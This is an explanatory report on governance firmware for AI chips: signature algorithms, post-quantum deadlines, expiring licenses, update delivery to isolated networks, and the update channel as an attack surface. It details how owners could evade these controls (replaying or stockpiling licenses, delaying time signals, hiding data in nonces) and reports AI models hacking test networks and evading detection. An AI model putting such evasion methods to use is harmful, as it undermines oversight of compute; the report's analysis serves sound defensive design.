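In CHIPS Alliance's published design, two fuses record whether a chip uses LMS or ML-DSA, so the choice is presumably permanent. The firmware file also has room for the same pair of signatures from the chip's owner, so a regulator that took over a similar slot would have both kinds of signature.

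A paired chip stays protected when one of its two signature algorithms is broken, without needing to receive any message. If someone broke elliptic-curve signatures in 2029, attackers could forge that signature, but the chip would still reject malicious firmware that lacked a valid post-quantum signature, even if its owner had refused every update since 2027. This avoids the ordering problem that makes it hard to revoke a stolen key. After the break, however, a thief would need to steal only the post-quantum key instead of both.

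Vought calls this kind of pairing "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaves the decision to each agency. That caution makes sense for a web server, whose operator can install a different algorithm later, but the case for pairing is much stronger in read-only code, which must work for as long as the chip is in service.

Pairing does not protect against a failure of the hash function that both signatures depend on. In Caliptra, both signatures cover the firmware only indirectly, through SHA-384 hashes. Nobody knows how to make malicious firmware with the same hash as a genuine release, but if someone found a way, the release's two signatures would also be valid for the malicious firmware.

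### What changed in 2026

AI coding agents helped break the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number twice in September. The old record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced on September 3 that he had factored an 862-bit number. Weis factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude on September 19 and gives the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That averages about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

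Claude's contribution was to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. The best published method for large numbers is still the number field sieve, and a standard formula gives its approximate cost for a number *N*:

cost ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as the 896-bit number. Factoring it would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs. A 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit number and would take on the order of a trillion GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also concludes that ordinary computers cannot feasibly factor 2,048-bit keys.

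In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to make 1,024-bit RSA keys even easier to attack, including one that makes signatures easier to forge. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

No regulator should now rely on a chip that accepts firmware signed with a 1,024-bit RSA key. The autumn results do not threaten the RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more that are more common in firmware signing. However, in Caliptra's threat model, CHIPS Alliance assumes that any algorithm with less than 128 bits of security offers none, and the US standard it cites rates 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits.

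In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. The news is hard to interpret because they did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

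*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

If Prince is right, the estimate of a trillion GPU-years may be of little use, since it assumes that attackers have only the published method. Without knowing how the new attacks scale, outsiders cannot tell whether 3,072-bit or 4,096-bit RSA would be safer than 2,048-bit. Designing a new chip around longer RSA keys because of the September figures would be a mistake. Treating existing firmware signatures as forgeable would also be premature, because neither the companies nor the government has said that anyone can forge them.

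ML-DSA is also in some doubt, because Anthropic published research in the same week that weakens the mathematics behind it. The company reported no practical break but described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses described in their joint statement are unrelated to this research.

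For governance firmware, this favors LMS as the second signature. If elliptic curves and lattices were both broken, a chip that relied on elliptic-curve signatures and ML-DSA would have no secure signature left, but one with LMS would still be secure as long as its hash functions were. ML-DSA is a better fit for licenses, provided the signers can replace the firmware that checks the licenses.

### The US timetable

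The US government has one schedule for national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, and another for civilian agencies.

| Deadline | Requirement | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | National security |
| 2030 | All equipment should support them, and firmware signing should use nothing else | National security |
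| 2031 | All systems should be quantum-resistant | National security |
| December 31, 2031 | High-value and high-impact systems must use post-quantum signatures | Civilian agencies |
| 2035 | Agencies should finish migrating the remaining systems | Civilian agencies |

Otto gives the 2027 date, and Stern's slides for an NSA presentation (2026) give the broader goals for 2030 and 2031. The NSA scheduled firmware signing ahead of most other uses, asking suppliers to support and prefer the new algorithms for it by 2025. The civilian signature deadline comes from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of June 22. The order also requires those systems to use post-quantum methods for exchanging encryption keys a year earlier, by the end of 2030. The 2035 date comes from Vought's memo.

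These deadlines do not directly cover private companies' AI data centers. However, the executive order calls for a proposed rule that would require certain federal contractors, which could include some cloud companies, to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. Government demand may also persuade chipmakers to include post-quantum checks in every chip they sell, but this won't add them to chips already in service. A chip bought in 2026 that can check only RSA signatures could still be running in 2031.

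Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They can move that quickly where they only have to change software they control.

### How long a fleet takes to follow

The best-known planned key replacement is in the internet's domain name system. DNSSEC protects domain name records with a chain of signatures, and ICANN uses the key at the top of the chain in its witnessed ceremonies. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and those that check signatures each store a copy of the top public key. To replace it, ICANN publishes a new key signed with the old one. A resolver that follows the automatic procedure trusts the new key only after seeing it for 30 days, which gives people time to notice if someone who stole the old key has introduced a false one.

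ICANN created the first key in 2010 and planned to replace it after about five years. It published the successor in July 2017 and planned to switch that October, but postponed the change two weeks beforehand because roughly 5 percent of the resolvers that had begun to report which keys they trusted still trusted only the old one. Some had failed to save the new key, and others used an old key that an operator had entered by hand. ICANN made the switch in October 2018, with few outages.

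The next change of the DNS root key is scheduled for October 11, 2026. ICANN published the new key 21 months in advance, compared with three months for the original 2017 date. Both the old and new keys are 2,048-bit RSA keys, so this replacement would not help if RSA were broken. Changing the algorithm would be harder, because every resolver would also need software that could check the new type of signature.

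The Secure Boot certificates on Windows PCs are an example of a replacement that needs several signers. Microsoft's 2011 certificates expire in June and October 2026, and it issued their successors in 2023. A PC that doesn't get the new certificates still starts, because PC firmware generally ignores the expiry date. But it can't receive new security fixes for the earliest stages of Windows startup, because Microsoft has to sign those with the newer certificates.

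One of Microsoft's new certificates authorizes later changes to the list of trusted signers, and a PC accepts it automatically only if it is signed with the manufacturer's Platform Key. Microsoft therefore needed signatures from many manufacturers to complete the replacement, including for models they no longer sold. If a manufacturer has closed or lost its key, the PC's owner may have to install the certificate by hand. The same problem would arise for governance firmware with several approvers if one of them had disappeared by the time a key needed replacing.

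Both replacements allowed years for preparation, and most of the owners had no reason to resist. A regulator could require an attestation report from each chip and so count the ready ones more accurately than ICANN could count resolvers, but it would still have to decide what to do about chips that never reported. A long overlap between old and new keys helps only if the chips can check the new signatures, so the replacement algorithm has to be in their read-only code before they are sold.

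## Getting new rules onto every chip, including isolated ones

A new ruleset has no effect until a chip runs it, even if its signatures are valid and every chip can check them, and the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip. Rollback protection stops a chip from returning to older rules, but freshness (having the newest valid rules) also requires some way to make the chip update.

### When publishing an update is enough

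When chips only report on themselves, the signers can publish an update and let owners install it when they like. Petrie and Aarne explain that this is enough because each report identifies the ruleset it covers. Suppose an AI developer wants to show a foreign government that a training run stayed below an agreed size, and its chips checked the run under release 7. If the government wants the stricter checks in release 8, it can reject the report, so the developer gains nothing by keeping the old rules.

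Publishing an update is also enough when it loosens the rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme that starts with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious AI accident, and only ever relaxes them. Owners would install each update because it allowed them to do more, but they could skip an update that repaired a flaw in the original restrictions.

Voluntary updates cannot enforce a new limit on a chip, because an owner who wants a larger training run can keep the old firmware.

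### The freeze attack

Security engineers call the withholding of newer updates a freeze attack. The Update Framework's *Security* describes an attacker who keeps answering a computer's requests with files the computer has already seen, so it has no sign that newer ones exist. Every file has a valid signature and an acceptable version number.

The Update Framework puts expiry dates on its signed files, so that trust in them lapses unless someone renews it. An attacker could still replay an old file that had not yet expired. An automated process therefore regularly signs a small timestamp file, which a computer downloads first when it checks for updates. This file gives the version and hash of another file, which lists the current version of everything else. If the newest timestamp file a computer can get has expired, something is blocking its updates. The key that signs the timestamp file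 has to stay online, where it is easier to steal, but a thief couldn't use it to approve new software.

The framework guarantees only that a computer will detect when it cannot update. Whoever builds the update system decides how the computer responds. A laptop could warn its owner, who would probably try another network. The owner of a governed chip may be the attacker, so the chip itself has to respond by stopping or slowing down.

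*A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes a related attack on devices that have been offline for a long time. The attacker offers the device firmware that is newer than its current version but older than the latest one, and that has a known vulnerability. If the attacker is a stranger on the network, the device can display the firmware's expiry date and ask its user to confirm. If the user is the attacker, the IETF suggests an online check with a trusted timestamp server, but a device on an isolated network can't reach one.

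### Three ways to force an update

The main proposals are to put an expiry date in the firmware, to put one in a separate license, or to let old firmware keep working but penalize owners who don't update.

#### Firmware that expires

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each firmware update specifies its own lifetime, for example three months, which a clock on the device measures. If the owner has not installed a newer update before that time runs out, the device locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of permitted uses. They suggest a lifetime of about one month for the earliest firmware, so that bug fixes spread quickly, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. Lifetimes might have to shrink again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

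The signers then have to produce something new before every deadline, even when they have nothing to change. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the deadline when the full group cannot agree. The IETF advises that the last firmware a company issues for a device should have no expiry date. That is sensible for a thermostat, but the owner of a governed chip could keep using that firmware forever. A baseline ruleset would make a missed deadline less damaging, although Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

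#### Licenses that name a minimum version

An operating license gives a chip permission to run and is separate from its firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license specify a minimum firmware version. The chip would stop if it ran too long without a new license, or if the license required a later version than the one installed. To retire release 7, the signers would start issuing licenses that require release 8, and a chip on release 7 would have to update before it could use one.

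The chip compares the versions itself, so the regulator does not need a report from it. The firmware can also stay the same for a year while the chip receives a new license every week, so the approvers don't have to review and sign unchanged code.

#### Attestation and penalties

Governments could instead require owners to attest to the firmware on all their chips, and retaliate against those who fall behind. Aarne and Petrie find that if chips can return to older firmware, an owner can install a new release, send the report and then go back. If chips cannot return, each owner has a reason to install the release later than everyone else. Frequent reports at unpredictable times would make it harder to go back secretly, but would not make owners install the release sooner.

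Commercial penalties may be enough to get companies to install updates. Petrie suggests that owners who refuse an update could lose their warranty or their "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases under US export rules. Aarne and Petrie mention that chips used to develop advanced models could send those models only to chips that can attest to a recent enough update. These measures would matter less to a state that already had enough chips and could train its own models.

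### How Petrie's license works

Petrie's 2024 design is the simplest of the licensing proposals, and he specifies it in the most detail. The regulator signs each license, which contains a chip ID, a number of clock cycles and the license's own ID. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its storage for a license. It may hold several, so that work need not stop at every renewal.
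2. It checks that the chip ID is its own, that the license ID is higher than any it has used, and that the number of cycles is reasonable (a negative number would fail). It also verifies the signature with the regulator's public key.
3. If no license passes, it sends an error message asking for more and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, the chip records the license ID in secure memory and then adds the cycles to its allowance.
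5. It reduces the allowance as it runs. At zero, it halts and returns to step 1.

In step 4, the chip records the ID before adding the cycles. Otherwise, an owner might cut the power between the two actions and use the license again.

Petrie meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use, which is all a simple on-off rule needs. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so a chip can compare them for signs of tampering. If the readings disagree, Petrie wants the chip to discard the rest of its license, because an owner could ignore a warning.

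Reusing a license is the most obvious attack. If the chip kept its record of used licenses in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory, use a license, then restore the copy and use the license again. A signature on the record would not prevent this, since the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie therefore prefers to record licenses in spare fuses, which nobody can reset, but he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them.

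An owner might also try to run thousands of chips on one license. The chip ID prevents this only if the owner cannot change it. A chip without a factory ID could generate a random one and store it in secure memory, where the owner can read it to request licenses but cannot change it. Owners might find workloads that never trigger the allowance check, so Petrie recommends tying the check to operations that happen constantly and are hard to disable. He leaves open how to protect the halting mechanism, because that depends on how the manufacturer builds it.

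The design depends on features the chip must already have. Petrie rates verified firmware with rollback protection as highly important, along with memory that an attacker cannot easily modify. A chip without spare secure memory could instead request a new license each time it starts, including random data in the request so that an old reply would not work. He gives medium importance to attestation, duplicate meters and protection against physical tampering. Without stronger hardware, a skilled attacker with expensive equipment could probably defeat the design on one chip, but Petrie hopes such attacks would be too unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

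### How long old rules can survive

Each license requires only the version that was the minimum when the regulator signed it. With 90-day licenses, an owner who starts a new one just before the signers publish a stricter ruleset can therefore keep the old rules for almost 90 days, and an owner who has stockpiled three can use them in turn to do so for about 270. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more.

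Shorter licenses reduce the delay but use up fuses faster if the chip burns one for each license:

| License length | Longest delay with one license | Longest delay with three | 10 spare fuses last | 100 spare fuses last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 21 days | 10 weeks | 1 year 11 months |
| 30 days | 30 days | 90 days | 10 months | 8 years 3 months |
| 90 days | 90 days | 270 days | 2 years 6 months | 24 years 8 months |

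The table assumes that the chip runs continuously. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license, because saving it would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner cannot. If a chip with 30-day licenses restarted every 10 days, 100 fuses would last less than three years. Monthly licenses are practical on a chip with about 100 spare fuses and few restarts, but a chip with only 10 spare fuses would need a different way to record them.

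A chip cannot burn a fuse for every one of Davidad's rule updates, which come every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. It could instead keep the latest ruleset number in ordinary memory and burn a fuse only once a month. But a restart would erase that memory, and the owner could then load any ruleset issued since the last fuse was burned. To prevent this, each ruleset would need an expiry date, and the chip would need a reliable way to tell the date.

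### Off-switches inside the chip

Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches avoids the need for a record of used licenses. Each of the chip's thousands of license-checking circuits, called security blocks, controls a simple but necessary function, such as addition or the routing of data, and has its own allowance, which is zero whenever the chip is switched on. A block gets more in this way:

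1. It generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authorizer, the party that issues licenses.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce.
4. The block verifies its license against the nonce and increases its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation and stops its function at zero.

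An old license will not work because the nonce has changed. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licenses a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion nonces, and the chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵. Owners also cannot stockpile licenses for a chip that is switched off. They might build up a large allowance on a running chip by renewing early, but they would lose it at the next restart.

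Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, so that chips can keep running during a network failure, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But a power cut would still reset every chip's allowance to zero, even for honest owners, and a data center that sends its nonces by courier would stay idle until the courier returned.

Because no update can change the signature algorithm in these circuits, Petrie would put several kinds of block on the same chip. One kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 of them for the license to reveal. After about 100 licenses, or roughly five years of monthly renewals with some restarts, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half of the bits. The eavesdropper would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new license, which would take around 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year if the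 block allowed one attempt per second.

Another kind replaces the random nonce with the block's ID and a counter. Daily licenses for five years would need about 2,000 antifuse bits in each block (an antifuse makes a permanent connection instead of breaking one, as a fuse does). The authorizer could predict the next counter value, so in principle it could sign licenses without receiving anything from the chip. But it could also sign them months ahead, which would let owners stockpile them again.

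The security blocks do not check which firmware the chip is running. To use them to force an update, the authorizer would have to require an attestation report of the new release before signing.

### Reaching an isolated network

AI developers may isolate a network to protect valuable models from theft. Davidad gives safety as another reason, because a very dangerous AI system should have no channel through which data could leave. He therefore requires all the core functions of flexHEG, the proposed design with a separate processor for enforcing rules, to work on a network that data can enter but not leave.

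Updates and licenses are signed files, so they can travel by any route. The routes differ mainly in what has to come back out:

| Route | What must leave the site | Can the owner save permissions for later? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical media | A list of chip IDs | Yes, unless usage reports also leave |
| Data diode | Nothing, once the regulator has the chip IDs | Yes, unless licenses expire on a date |
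| Broadcast | Nothing | Yes, by recording it, unless it expires on a date |
| Challenge-response | New nonces for each license, about 10 kB in total | Not for a chip that is switched off |

Physical media are the simplest way to get new rules onto isolated chips. In Petrie's 2024 design, the owner of an isolated network collects the chip IDs and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and someone carries the licenses in. Even if each license had a 1,620-byte LMS signature, the signatures for 100,000 chips would take up only about 160 MB. Each delivery takes staff time and security checks, so owners will want long-lasting licenses and several at once, both of which keep old rules in force longer.

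A data diode is a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction, for example with a light source at one end of a fiber and only a sensor at the other. Petrie and Aarne suggest using one to deliver frequent licenses without creating a way for data to leave. The sender can't tell whether a file arrived intact, so it has to send each one more than once. The regulator also gets no evidence that a chip has updated or is still in the building. Licenses that name a minimum version work well here because the chip checks its own version, but penalties based on attestation require another route for reports to leave.

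A broadcast sends the same signed message to every chip. Davidad would deliver his ten-minute updates this way, using a diode to bring them into the isolated network. He would also use signed satellite signals to check a chip's location without needing a reply from the chip. Broadcasting is cheap, and the sender doesn't have to know where the chips are, but a smuggled chip can receive the message as easily as a registered one. If a chip needed only the message to keep running, the message would have to list the chips that should stop.

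With challenge-response, a chip sends out a nonce and accepts only a reply that matches it. This gives the best evidence that a reply is fresh, but it requires data to leave the site regularly. For the embedded off-switches, Petrie estimates about 10 kB of nonces per chip and acknowledges that sending them may raise concerns about data theft, especially at isolated data centers. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10 kB covers only about 600 blocks, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB. A site with 100,000 chips would therefore send between 1 and 16 GB for each round of licenses.

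Random nonces look like encrypted data, so a guard who inspected the outgoing file couldn't tell whether someone had hidden secrets in it. At 1 GB a day, a 1,000 GB model would take almost three years to leak, but a password or a signing key would fit into one chip's share of the file. The design has a partial safeguard. If someone replaced a block's nonce with stolen data, the license that came back would not match, and that block would stop. Guards could also reject any file with more nonces than the site has blocks. A developer that follows Davidad's requirement strictly would still have to rule out challenge-response.

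### Clocks and cycle counters

A chip that receives licenses through a one-way data diode cannot prove that it has used the old ones. The remaining defense against saved licenses is an expiry date, which the chip can enforce only if it has a trustworthy source of time.

Broadcast time signals look like a way to avoid putting a clock in each chip. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard from July, defines signed "ticks" that a central service sends to many devices. Each tick starts a new period, and devices judge freshness by the latest tick instead of their own clocks. In one version, the ticks contain a number that always increases, so a device can reject any tick older than the last one it accepted.

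These ticks work when whoever controls the receiver wants it to have the right time. The IETF's earlier *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* warns that anyone who blocks ticks can hold a device in a past period. Numbering the ticks can reveal missing or reordered ones, but not a steady delay. Suppose each tick allows a governed chip to run for ten minutes. The owner could switch the chip off for 30 days, record all 4,320 ticks, and then play them back at normal speed while recording the new ones. The chip could then run indefinitely, always 30 days behind on the rules.

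A real-time clock on the chip would expose the delay because it keeps running while the chip is off. But the clock needs a battery, and the owner has physical access to both. If the battery failed, the chip would have to stop until it received the correct date from a source the owner could not fake. The chip could issue a single nonce and wait for a signed reply containing both the nonce and the date. A broadcast would not be enough, because the owner could replay an old one. A 128-bit nonce is only 32 hexadecimal characters, so a guard at an isolated site could copy it onto paper and carry it out.

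A cycle counter needs no battery, and slowing the chip down gains the owner no extra computation. But the counter stops when the chip does, so a 90-day license measured in cycles lasts 360 days on a chip that runs a quarter of the time. Petrie and Aarne note that an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save up usage time. They suggest requiring usage reports, but these would have to leave the site.

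Limiting a license by both computation and time would be safer than using either limit alone. Chandra and colleagues describe a license with a computing budget, a start date and an end date. The chip halts when it uses up the budget or reaches the end date. The end date stops owners from saving the license for later, and the budget limits how much computation they could gain by tampering with the clock.

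### Chips reported lost

An owner may claim that some chips cannot attest to the new rules because they were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie point out that the chips might instead be in a secret data center. If the regulator relied only on attestation, 1,000 such chips could keep operating under the old rules for the rest of their working lives. The regulator could punish the owner, but it would first have to prove that the owner had lied about the loss.

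Expiring licenses limit the damage even without that proof, because the missing chips stop working when their licenses run out. Petrie would require regular approval instead of sending a shutdown command because no command can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown location, has no internet connection and is shielded from radio signals. He also suggests surprise inspections, after which the regulator would issue no more licenses for any chips it could not find. A regulator could also issue the first license only after a chip had arrived at its declared address, so that a chip stolen on the way would never work.

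With embedded off-switches, an owner could mix nonces from a hidden chip with those from registered ones, because a random nonce does not show which chip produced it. To prevent this, the authorizer would have to require each chip to sign its nonces with its identity key, or at least strictly limit each owner's requests. Petrie's 2024 licenses avoid this problem because each one names its chip.

### The last state to install

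Chips that cannot return to old firmware give rival states a reason to delay updates. Suppose two states agree to ban a type of training, and release 8 contains the ban. One state installs it on the first day and cannot go back. The other waits until release 7 expires on day 89, so for 88 days only it can do the banned training. If both states expect this, neither will want to update early, and the new rules will take effect only when the old release expires.

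Shorter lifetimes reduce the advantage of waiting to install new rules, and fixed dates could remove most of it. For example, release 8 could contain the new rules but leave them inactive until March 1, and release 7 could expire on every chip that same day. A state that installed release 8 early would then lose nothing. This requires an expiry date that is the same for every chip, instead of a period that begins at installation. It also requires a real-time clock, because cycle counters would reach the end of release 7 at different times on different chips.

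The same approach would be harmful for a security repair because it would leave every chip vulnerable until the agreed date. A repair should take effect as soon as a chip installs it, and the signers should immediately raise the minimum version in new licenses. They cannot recall licenses they have already issued, so an owner who wants to keep the flaw can do so until those licenses expire.

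## The update channel as an attack surface

Expiry dates and licenses that push a security repair onto every chip would push a malicious release just as effectively, provided it had valid signatures. The main security objection to changeable governance firmware starts from this fact:

1. An update mechanism can change the behavior of every governed chip.
2. Whoever controls the mechanism, or finds a flaw in it, gains that power.
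3. Rules that nobody can change give nobody that power.
4. Updates therefore concentrate risk in a way that fixed rules would not.

### Testing the argument

How far a malicious release spreads depends on how chips get their updates. If owners choose when to install releases, an attacker has to wait for them, and some chips will still be on old firmware a year later. Expiry dates force owners to update. Under the three-month lifetimes that Aarne and Petrie use as an example, one bad release could reach nearly every working chip within three months, including chips on isolated networks, whose owners would have to carry it in. A malicious release therefore spreads furthest under the designs that best enforce new rules.

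If k of n approvers must sign each release, no single thief or government controls the update channel. But a flaw in the installer, the code that checks a new release and writes it to storage, can let an attacker bypass the signatures, however many approvers are required. The attacker must still deliver a malicious file to the chip. The chip's owner can do this easily, but a distant attacker would also have to break into the systems that deliver updates.

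Spreading enforcement over several components reduces the danger from any one of them. Ansari calls flexHEG's guarantee processor a single point of failure and contrasts it with thousands of small security blocks. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers, but warn that a single compromised one might then sabotage the chip. A majority vote among three processors would avoid this, because an attacker would need to compromise two to stop the chip or loosen its rules.

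The claim about fixed rules is the weakest part of the argument. A flaw in unchangeable firmware also affects every chip that carries it, and anyone who learns of it can exploit it until the chips are scrapped. Some fixed designs still give one party power over the whole fleet. Nobody can update Petrie's embedded off-switches, but their license issuer can stop every chip by refusing to sign licenses. Fixed firmware does prevent harmful firmware changes after sale.

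The standard argument for allowing updates is that unchangeable firmware leaves known flaws open for the life of the chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists forced updates as an advantage of licensing because they let manufacturers patch new vulnerabilities remotely, which strengthens the chip's other mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that chips stay useful for the most advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after their successors launch. A flaw found halfway through a chip's life could therefore matter for years.

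Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone finds a serious flaw in the code that enforces the rules, and a 2 percent chance each year that an attacker captures the update channel. Over five years, fixed chips have a 41 percent chance of losing their rules. Updatable chips can receive a repair, but they have a 10 percent chance of a captured channel. If capture did no more harm than losing the rules, updates would be much safer. If it did more than about four times as much harm, fixed chips would be safer. (The calculation ignores damage done before a repair arrives, which makes updatable chips look slightly safer than they are.)

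Capture could easily be that harmful on chips that run essential services, where O'Gara and colleagues expect successful attacks to cause serious disruption. Fixed rules make the most sense on these chips, if the rule is narrow, nobody expects to revise it, and its code is short enough to prove correct. Updates make more sense when the code is long or new, the policy is likely to change, and no single party can sign a release. Most proposals combine the two, with permanent startup code beneath replaceable firmware. The objection to fixed code still applies in full to the startup code, and every later check depends on that code.

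### Faster attackers

AI has probably raised both of the yearly risks in that example. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes another network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

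Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 percent on individual tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not break into fully hardened targets, and it scored only 52 percent on tasks that required evading detection.

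None of these tests involved chip firmware. They are still relevant because chipmakers write, build and sign firmware on company networks, and an intruder there could take over the update channel without finding any flaw in a chip. The results suggest that firmware builders need fully hardened systems with people monitoring them around the clock. They also weaken the case for using code that cannot be updated and that nobody has proved correct, since its flaws will be found sooner.

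### What an attacker might want

An attacker who wants to remove the governance rules is usually the chip's owner. The owner needs to change only its own chips and is willing to deliver the update file itself, but it wants to hide the change from the regulator. Attestation is the main way to detect the change.

An attacker could use a malicious update to spy on the chip's owner. Gu and colleagues point out that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. The GPU System Processor, which manages the chip, can reportedly access all of that memory. Malicious firmware on this processor could read a secret AI model, and confidential computing would not prevent it, because its protections rely on the same firmware. A spy would prefer to send the malicious release to one company and the ordinary release to everyone else. A data diode would keep the stolen data from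 leaving the site over the network.

CNAS cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency, as a warning about badly designed hardware controls. The chip had a built-in backdoor that gave officials access to private data. The government announced the backdoor in 1993, so buyers could avoid the chip, and most did. With an update channel, however, a government could add a backdoor after people had bought the chips. Davidad proposes permanent limits on future updates, which could prevent this by forbidding updates that make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues consider key parts of his plan probably infeasible for the first versions.

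An attacker who wants to disable chips in bulk, such as a state at the start of a war, doesn't need to understand the rules. A release that fails to start is enough. The attacker also doesn't need to stay hidden for long, but has to reach as many chips as possible before anyone reacts. Delays between groups of chips therefore protect against this aim better than against spying. (A lawful controller could also disable chips on purpose, which is a matter of coercion.)

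### Where an attacker could break in

| Point on the path | What an attacker gains | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A hidden flaw that every approver may sign | Independent review |
| Build | Malicious code in a genuine release, although the source looks clean | Reproducible builds by each approver |
| Signing | Valid signatures on any file | Several approvers, with keys in separate hardware |
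| Distribution | Control over which chips get which signed release, and when | Expiry dates and a public log of releases |
| Installer | A way around the signatures, or chips that cannot start | Small, proven code and a recovery image |
| Startup check | Unapproved firmware that runs after every restart | Small, proven read-only code |

An attacker gains more by breaking in near the start of the update path. Malicious source code passes every later check, because the builders, signers and chips all treat it as genuine. An attacker who controls only distribution can't alter a signed file, but can withhold a fix.

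Servers also have a management channel, the baseboard management controller. This small separate computer lets staff operate a server remotely, even when its main processor is off. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker may use it to reach the GPU's settings. Attackers already exploit flaws in these controllers to take over machines, according to Eclypsium's *What the White House's AI Action Plan Means for Infrastructure*. A chip should therefore check the signature on every update itself, whichever channel delivered it.

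### Three incidents

#### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. By September 2019, attackers had entered the company's systems. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In early 2020, the attackers planted software on the build server that inserted a backdoor while Orion was compiling and then restored the original source file. SolarWinds signed the backdoored program as usual and shipped it in updates from March to June.

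Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The White House estimated that the attackers went on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye found the backdoor that December while investigating a breach of its own network. The US cybersecurity agency ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, and SolarWinds published clean versions within days, but victims took months to find and remove the intruders.

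Reproducible builds would have been the best defense for governed chips. Approvers who compiled the reviewed source on their own computers would have got a different hash from the manufacturer's and refused to sign. Source review alone would have missed the backdoor. A trial on a few chips would probably have missed it too, because the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and broke nothing.

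#### Viasat, 2022

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network. By Viasat's account, they entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages the modems, and sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect.

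The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, operators lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia. The modems were not permanently damaged, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was the fastest way to get many customers back online.

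The modems apparently accepted commands because they came from the management network. A governed chip should require approvers' signatures, made on separate systems, for any command that can erase firmware or settings. A recovery image that the management channel could not overwrite would have let the modems repair themselves.

#### CrowdStrike, 2024

The largest of the three incidents was an accident. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs in the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent out a data file describing suspicious behavior for Falcon to look for. The file called for 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read the missing value and crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the file through.

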